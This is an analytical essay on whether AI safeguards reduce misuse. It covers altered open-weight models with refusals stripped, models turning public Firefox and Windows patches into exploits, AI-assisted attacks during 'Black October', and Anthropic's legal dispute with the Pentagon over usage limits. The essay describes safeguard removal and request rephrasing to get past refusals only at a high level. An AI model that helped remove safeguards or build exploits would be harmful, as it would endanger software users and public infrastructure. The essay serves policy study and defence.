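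The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these instructions could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models in the survey. The true share could be higher or lower, since they could not see the other models' instructions. SentinelOne and Censys sell security services, so they have an interest in the problem appearing serious.

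Hugging Face could make switching harder by removing altered models, but it seems to have done little so far. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 openly marketed by its creator for offensive hacking. In November the site still hosted another altered GLM-5.3 from the same creator, along with other people's models advertised for attacks. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but the company did not explain why it had removed one such model and left the others.

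A more thorough clean-up would probably work much like the booter seizures. Determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves or find an altered copy elsewhere, and the developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms take altered models down. A casual user who finds nothing on the largest site might stop there, so the clean-up would lower *s* mostly among the least committed people.

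### What attackers lose by switching

The best unguarded model an attacker can use depends on their computing resources. An organised group can rent machines to run the largest ones, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, while a lone user with a laptop can run only a much smaller one. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that this difference would disappear if someone offered a frontier model with its guardrails removed as a paid service from a country that tolerated it.

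Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, though careful alteration need not do much damage. Tech Against Terrorism's test of abliterated models measured their willingness to comply. CBS News reports that a small Llama model's safety score fell from 97 to around 3 after alteration. A model that agrees to everything may still give wrong answers, so a score of 3 does not mean that *u* is high.

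Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 now has a *u* close to *g* for building software exploits, though the model is further behind on long, multi-stage attacks. A criminal who needs a single working exploit therefore loses little by switching, while one who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion still loses quite a lot.

### How much a model helps in the laboratory

Whether blocked attackers switch models matters little if the guarded model would not have helped them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps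 for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these cannot explain the result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette.

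With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62.

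For the three central tasks together, the combined estimate was about 1.3 times. Applied to a base rate of 6.6%, that makes *g* − *z* about two percentage points, so blocking 100 such novices would avert about two successes even if none of them switched to an unguarded model. Those successes would also not amount to a weapon, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the participants did not have to combine the steps into one project.

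The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The trial used the leading models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI o3, with GPT-5 arriving near the end of the trial. Open-weight models have since overtaken them, so the trial may be better evidence of what a novice could now get from an unguarded model than of what the best guarded models could provide. Hong and colleagues say the trial should not serve as a worst-case estimate.

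### Novices, criminals and states

The value of *s* differs greatly between attackers. The rates below are invented, but their order follows the evidence above. The last two columns give the share of the safeguards' benefit that switching cancels and the number of successful attacks averted per 100 blocked attempts.

| Attacker | *s* | *g* | *u* | *z* | Benefit cancelled | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
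| Novice | 30% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 15% | 3.4 |
| Organised criminal | 90% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 60% | 6 |
| State hacker | 100% | 60% | 58% | 50% | 80% | 2 |

Novices seem the least likely to switch. Many act on impulse or curiosity, they may not know that altered models exist, and they can usually run only small ones. They also have few skills of their own to use instead. The critics' premise is weakest for this group, although an unguarded service in a browser could quickly raise both *s* and *u*.

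Nearly all organised criminals might switch when blocked, because they want money and can rent computing power or pay someone to alter a model. In the example, the safeguards still avert more attacks per 100 blocked attempts by criminals than by novices, because criminals can do more with a good model and so lose more when their second choice is slightly worse. But criminals are also better at avoiding blocks, and their lower *b*, which the table leaves out, could easily reverse the order.

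State hackers can remove the safeguards from the largest open-weight models or use private ones, so *s* is probably close to 1. They also have experienced staff and their own tools, so *z* is high and any model adds less. State-linked groups have used Claude anyway, so blocking them may still slow and inconvenience them, but it seems unlikely to stop an operation that a government considers important.

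*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how such an attack may happen. It defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette that a major attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one. He thinks a developer can make a hosted model very secure against consistent misuse by using every available layer of protection, so attackers will succeed with models that lack this protection.

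If he is right, the first such attack would not prove that safeguards only send people elsewhere, though critics may say it does. Suppose well-guarded models blocked 1,000 would-be attackers, and 990 gave up while ten moved to an unguarded model. Any attack that followed would come from an unguarded model, just as it would if all 1,000 had moved. Knowing which model was used in a successful attack is therefore almost no help in estimating how many people the safeguards stopped.

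The formula leaves out that a developer can no longer monitor an attacker who has left its service. An attacker who moves to a weaker model may be less likely to succeed, but also less likely to be caught beforehand. When a developer has identified a dangerous user, it may sometimes be better to inform the authorities before closing the account.

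## Whether delay gives defenders time to prepare

Safety research could still reduce misuse by giving defenders a head start, even if the critics are right that dangerous capabilities end up with everyone, that safeguards don't go with them, and that blocked attackers switch to other models. If defenders repair a weakness before criminals get a model that can exploit it, the criminals gain less from the model. AISI gives this as one reason for measuring the lag between hosted and open-weight models. It calls the head start "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before the same capabilities become available without safeguards.

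### Adaptation and nonproliferation

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Reaching a capability first is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Toner argues that trying to stop the spread entirely would need ever more intrusive controls. She wants governments to treat a capability's first appearance as a warning and prepare before it spreads. If she is right, testing hosted models for dangerous capabilities is useful even if every safeguard on them eventually fails, because defenders can learn from the tests what to prepare for.

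*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The measures it describes help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. A hospital could prepare for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, by patching its software to keep intruders out and maintaining tested backups in case they get in.

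Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping defences across society, to nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful models. They expect such limits to be hard to enforce and to concentrate AI in a few companies. They also consider the limits brittle, because one leak or uncooperative developer can undo them and leave a society that relied on them with little other protection.

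Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the most dangerous AI capabilities to nuclear weapons materials, and want governments to track advanced chips, secure model weights against theft and insist on safeguards. Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists, who have far fewer resources than states and so are easier to stop from getting these capabilities. They also argue that some technologies favour the attacker, because a terrorist has to release an engineered virus only once to create a need for constant protection.

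Nonproliferation and better defences can work together, because nonproliferation gives defenders more time even if it eventually fails, and better defences limit the damage when it does. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, list society's resilience as one of four things to weigh before an open release. People disagree mainly about how much defences improve in the extra time and whether the controls also keep useful tools from defenders. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on both questions for hacking.

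### How much exposure a delay removes

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hosted model finds a flaw in widely used software, a fix is ready the same day, and owners patch half of the remaining exposed systems every two months. The share still exposed after *t* months is

*E*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/2)

If criminals get a similar model after four months, 25% of the systems are still exposed, compared with about 9% after seven months. The three extra months would cut the number of exposed systems by almost two-thirds. Measured lags for hacking have mostly been between four and seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 near the upper end.

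The result is sensitive to what happens before and after the patching:

| Assumption | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix ready at once | 25% | 9% |
| Fix takes two months to write | 50% | 18% |
| Fix ready at once, but 10% of owners never install it | 33% | 18% |

Large companies may patch faster than this. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 firms take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. If they patched at a steady rate and took 40 days on average, about 5% of their systems would still be exposed after four months. But Hellekson, whose company sells a patching service, also says every company has a backlog of flaws it has never fixed. Hospitals and town councils with few technical staff are probably slower.

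A small percentage can still mean many victims. If ten million servers run the software, 9% is 900,000 servers, and an attacker with an automated tool can search for all of them. The example also covers only flaws that defenders find, and patching those does not protect against others that attackers may find later.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing because it expected other developers to match Claude Mythos Preview before long. In April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and invited about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, to use it on their own software, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). OpenAI followed with Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open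 Source for the AI Era*. Both programmes also give selected defenders early access to strong models.

By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

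More is public about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 such projects. An outside security firm, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked findings by reproducing the flaw and reassessing how serious it was. Anthropic then looked for an existing fix and wrote a report to the maintainers, who had to design and release a patch. By 22 May people had checked only 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated as serious. Of those 1,752, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

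Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has since audited the public ledger where Anthropic tracks these findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it benefits from attention to the subject, but it doesn't obviously benefit from finding that Anthropic's results are modest. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

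| Date | Candidate flaws | Reported, not yet fixed | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 455 (serious only) | 75 (serious only) | Anthropic |
| September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 | Garrity |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 | Infosecurity Magazine |

By November, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the 5,276 findings that Garrity counted as valid and unique. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes.

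The number of fixes is probably higher. In September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as its ledger, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many of the unfixed findings also matter less than Anthropic first suggested. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had checked 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Leaving those 19 unpatched puts nobody at risk, but checking them took time he could have spent on real vulnerabilities.

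In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic said it withheld them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders have to take the largest claims on trust.

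Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, Microsoft released its largest update ever in October, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude.

No one seems to have published how many of these fixes users have installed. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 unknown flaws in popular Java libraries, but Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that companies using the libraries stay exposed until they apply the fixes. The two companies rewrite each fix for the older versions their customers still run, which spares those customers a risky upgrade, but everyone else has to wait for the public release.

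The programmer jyn, who thinks Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good, argues that installing fixes is now the hard part. Critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update, and repairing one operating system doesn't protect a power grid that runs a different, older one. The work before installation is slow too. The team behind OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and was getting roughly 70 by August. Stronger models have sped up the search for flaws far more than the work of handling and fixing them, so defenders have probably spent much of the lag waiting for that work to be done.

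### From a Firefox fix to a Firefox user

Mozilla used its preparation time better than most. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's account of the work, describes a bug in the code that lays out tables on a web page. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks, had missed it for years. Several of the other bugs let an attacker escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox handles a website's content, but only after taking over that process with a different bug. Many of the 271 flaws would therefore have been harmless on their own, but fixing one can block an attack that needs several.

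A security fix doesn't protect people until it reaches their computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix can appear in the published code before users receive it. During this "patch gap", an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people still using the old version. This used to take scarce expertise. In tests on 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits without help, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. It also built eight full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

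Open-weight models can now do some of this. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each new Firefox version came out, and it compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused to help.

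The $1,000 excludes preparation costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Chrome without a successful attack, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models. A criminal would also have to get victims to visit the page, and then to avoid detection.

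The attacks on the most recent versions needed two flaws, one revealed by a published fix and another that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. So months after Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, the browser still contained a flaw that an open-weight model could exploit. The flaw may have been in code added after that search. Either way, Mozilla can't search Firefox once and consider it safe.

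The patch gap also makes late fixes riskier. When only a few trusted partners had a model that could turn patches into attacks, publishing a fix a few days before shipping it carried little risk. After GLM-5.3's release, a project still working through its backlog gives attackers a hint each time it publishes a fix early. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates weekly, but that is several days too slow when an attack takes one or two days.

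### Black October

A run of serious flaws and break-ins about two months after GLM-5.3's announcement led some security workers to call the month "Black October". The worst flaws were in PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites use, and could let an attacker take control of a site's server. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that two groups found them using AI. Calif used OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to repair widely used software, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work.

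The PHP Foundation announced on 20 October that it would release a fix the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone then accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used AI to work out the remaining details more than 12 hours before the patch was due. A security company published its own version of the fix about six hours early, which gave attackers more to study. Several European governments took websites offline until they could patch them.

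Secrecy might not have lasted much longer anyway. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, the head of the security company Chainguard, as saying that his team had been told only that something was coming in PHP. He said they found the same flaw that night by giving a leading model a very simple request. Amazon reported attacks using the flaw from 17 October, four days before the fix. Defenders with early access to strong models had found the flaw, which was over 20 years old, but some attackers had evidently found it too.

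Reports of the damage are mixed. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. But its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had heard only anecdotal evidence of successful break-ins, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. The security firm Hunt.io said that a day after the fix, the criminals it tracked still did not seem to have a working tool. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's report unless the early attackers were a different and more capable group.

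Other attacks that month succeeded. Reuters reported that one criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, according to the Center for AI Safety. Hackers also used models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Elon Musk's AI company to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). Moonshot publishes open-weight models but also offers access to its models on its own servers, and the public details do not establish whether the hackers used those servers.

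None of October's attacks seems to have a firm public link to a downloaded open-weight model, though such a link would be hard to establish if the criminals ran the model privately. But the attack in Latin America shows that criminals could do a great deal with the help of hosted models. If attackers get past the safeguards on those models, defenders can run out of time to prepare before any open-weight model catches up.

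### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Anthropic warned in April that the fallout from the spread of Mythos-level capabilities "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. In May it said it had not released Mythos-class models to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such models and potentially causing severe harm.

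Nathan Lambert, who had called the spread of these capabilities inevitable, argued some weeks after GLM-5.3's release that such fears were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and anyone could download it, yet little had visibly changed. He concluded that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. It would clearly have led to more incidents, he wrote, but the increase would have looked like an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump in risk.

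Black October came soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that he largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it because he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing. The Firefox attack supports his view that finding an exploit is only one of several steps towards harm.

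VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 also support his view, though they predate GLM-5.3. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but that attackers were not exploiting more of them than a year earlier. Stenberg thinks the bugs AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use, which would help explain why exploitation did not rise too.

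What happened after August is still weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. Mozilla had not yet fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, and criminals could have used the model to search for them at the same time as Mozilla. Glasswing's other partners also had four months to repair their most important software. If the world coped with GLM-5.3 partly because of that work, this is evidence that the delay was valuable, and Lambert can't use it to show that the delay was unnecessary.

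The small number of open-source fixes counts against this reply. Glasswing did little to improve the protection of open-source projects between April and August, so if an open-weight model was going to cause serious trouble, it might have been expected to do so there. But two or three months may be too short for the trouble to appear, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover a theft late. Lambert's modest claim that society would not have collapsed seems right so far, but it is much less certain whether the delay prevented much harm. Researchers could learn more by comparing attacks on software that Glasswing's partners had repaired with attacks on similar, unrepaired software.

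Anthropic's warning is harder to test because the company never specified how much harm would count as severe. Readers might disagree about whether a month in which governments take websites offline qualifies. People inside the leading companies have since become more pessimistic. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports that after the PHP disclosure, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he no longer expected the world to fix all the bugs, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic doubted there would be time to patch critical infrastructure. Both companies sell AI tools for defence. Prince also expects a couple of very bad years but thinks that fixing old flaws will leave the internet safer in the end.

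### Open models as defensive tools

Limiting access to the strongest models may also slow defenders down. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, asked policymakers in a published letter not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies accepted that these models have "real and distinct risks". They argued that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find flaws, simulate attacks and respond to them.

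Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. In a blog post days later, he replied by disputing the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought it at least as likely that they make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to a hosted model.

The companies' argument fits the experience of Hugging Face, whose investigators used an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly help attackers, accept that its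 capabilities can also help people secure their systems.

Most organisations would never have been Glasswing partners, and a small security team might have had no comparable tool before GLM-5.3. Z.ai made this argument when it announced the model, and promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide access for defensive work, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. An open-weight model also lets a company examine confidential logs on its own machines. But an open release gives attackers the model on the same day, so the small team gets no head start. Better tools for finding flaws also don't address the staff shortages that keep many small organisations from installing existing fixes.

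A developer could get some of both benefits by first offering a model to a wide range of defenders on its own servers and publishing the weights much later. The two weeks between Z.ai's announcement and release were far too short for this. At the patching rate in the example above, about 85% of systems would still be exposed after two weeks, even if every fix had been ready on the first day.

### Where defences are slow to build

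A delay helps defenders less when defences take years to put in place. If the share of targets still exposed halves every two years instead of every two months, 89% remain exposed after a four-month lag and 82% after a seven-month lag. The extra three months protect about one in twelve of the remaining targets, compared with almost two-thirds in the software example.

Biology looks more like this slower case. A software company can copy a finished patch to every customer at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised a little under a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Cleaning the air in public buildings would help against many airborne diseases, but it requires equipment in a vast number of rooms.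 Some measures could be quicker because far fewer organisations would have to act. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Many biological defences reveal less to attackers than software patches do. A better air filter doesn't help anyone design a virus, whereas a Firefox fix can show where the browser was weak. Health authorities can therefore take years to put many of these defences in place without creating anything like the patch gap.

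This makes the argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stronger for biology than for hacking. Delaying the spread of a capability prevents the misuse that would have happened in the meantime, but the delay has to last years to give a country much help in building its defences. Toner's buffer also starts too late if it begins when a model first demonstrates the capability, because governments would have to start building biological defences well before then, without knowing whether or when such a model will appear.

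## Whether a developer can keep its models out of its own government's wars

Slowing the spread of a capability does not constrain a government that can already buy the best models. The critics' fourth premise is that states can compel developers to cooperate or can build their own models. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the closest thing to a public test of this premise. The government threatened to compel Anthropic, but instead blacklisted the company and looked for other suppliers.

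### Four means of restriction

A developer can try to limit how its government uses a model by setting contract terms, training the model to refuse, controlling where the model runs, or withdrawing the service.

A contract can forbid particular uses, but the government has to agree to the terms, and the developer has to find out if officials break them, which is hard when the work is secret. A court might award compensation, but it would probably act too late to affect a military operation. A government that dislikes the terms can also buy from a competitor.

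Trained refusals don't depend on anyone discovering a breach, because the model itself declines the task. But if the government has the weights, its engineers can remove the refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. If it uses a hosted model, it can ask the developer for a version that refuses less. Officials can also rephrase a request until the model accepts it.

A developer has more control over a model that runs on its own servers. But armed forces usually do secret work on classified networks that outsiders can't reach. Once a copy of the model runs on such a network, the developer may have little more control over it than over an open-weight model.

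The developer can also stop supplying the model. The government may be able to keep using its existing copy until it becomes outdated, or it may use the law to force the developer to keep supplying the model. In the US, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give government orders priority. It is unclear whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests.

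### The break with the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was therefore already a military supplier when the dispute began, and it did not object to military work in general.

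Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted it to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which attack without a human deciding on each target, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose. It has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two excluded purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used in future.

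In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later he called the company a threat. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that a judge later pointed out the contradiction, since using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The government does not seem to have used the act.

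On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, in the judge's words "even if unrelated to the military" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ban went much further than refusing Anthropic's terms, because many large technology companies do some work for the Pentagon.

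The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But it also wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government considers Claude a security risk, but replacing a model that staff use every day evidently takes time.

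### Claude in the Iran war

The US and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February. Salvaggio cites a Wall Street Journal report that military officials used Claude for targeting advice hours after Trump blacklisted its developer. He also cites a Washington Post report that the armed forces had combined Claude with Maven, a targeting and intelligence system made by the software company Palantir. A month later the Post reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

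These reports rely on unnamed sources. The court documents establish that the military used Claude from 2024 and that the government blacklisted Anthropic, but not what Claude did in Iran. The reports are plausible because the Pentagon was still removing Claude months later, but nobody has published the officers' requests or Claude's answers.

It is even less clear whether Claude had any part in the worst known strike of the war. On the first day, US missiles reportedly hit a girls' primary school next to a military compound in Minab, killing more than 150 people, mostly children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* cites a Bloomberg report that blamed "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI", with some personnel involved relying too heavily on Maven's AI features to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible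 for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven has many parts besides Claude, so the report does not show that Claude chose the school.

Even if every press report is accurate, the military may not have broken Anthropic's terms. Advising officers on bombing targets in another country is neither running a fully autonomous weapon nor domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". Anthropic did not ask for its model to be kept out of war altogether, so the episode is poor evidence that a government can override a developer that does.

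The protection offered by Anthropic's limit on weapons depends on how carefully people check the model's advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A fully autonomous weapon would attack all 20. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes would prevent 16 of those attacks, while hurried reviewers who catch 40% would prevent only 8. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, a rule against autonomous weapons leaves much of the danger in place.

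### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two procurement laws against it. A federal court in California heard the challenge to the designation under an older defence procurement law. The challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The Week quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic and called the measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon had cited Anthropic's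 dealings with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level.

The government had also argued that Anthropic might keep a backdoor into its models and sabotage them. Lin found that the company had no such access to models running in national security systems. That finding helped Anthropic in court, but it also suggests that a developer has little control over a model after delivery, since without access it presumably can't intervene to enforce its terms.

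The appeals court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin responded to this argument in her later ruling that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and the models that would replace it are just as hard to inspect.

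On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law does not require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it does.

The majority cited one agency where Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and a possible Pentagon operation that, according to Anthropic, would have broken its terms of use. The Pentagon warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Katsas wrote that it was reasonable to fear Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic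 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This matters for safety research because, on this reasoning, a refusal that works as the developer intended can be grounds for excluding the developer. Most leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the same law could presumably be used against any of them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree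 to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

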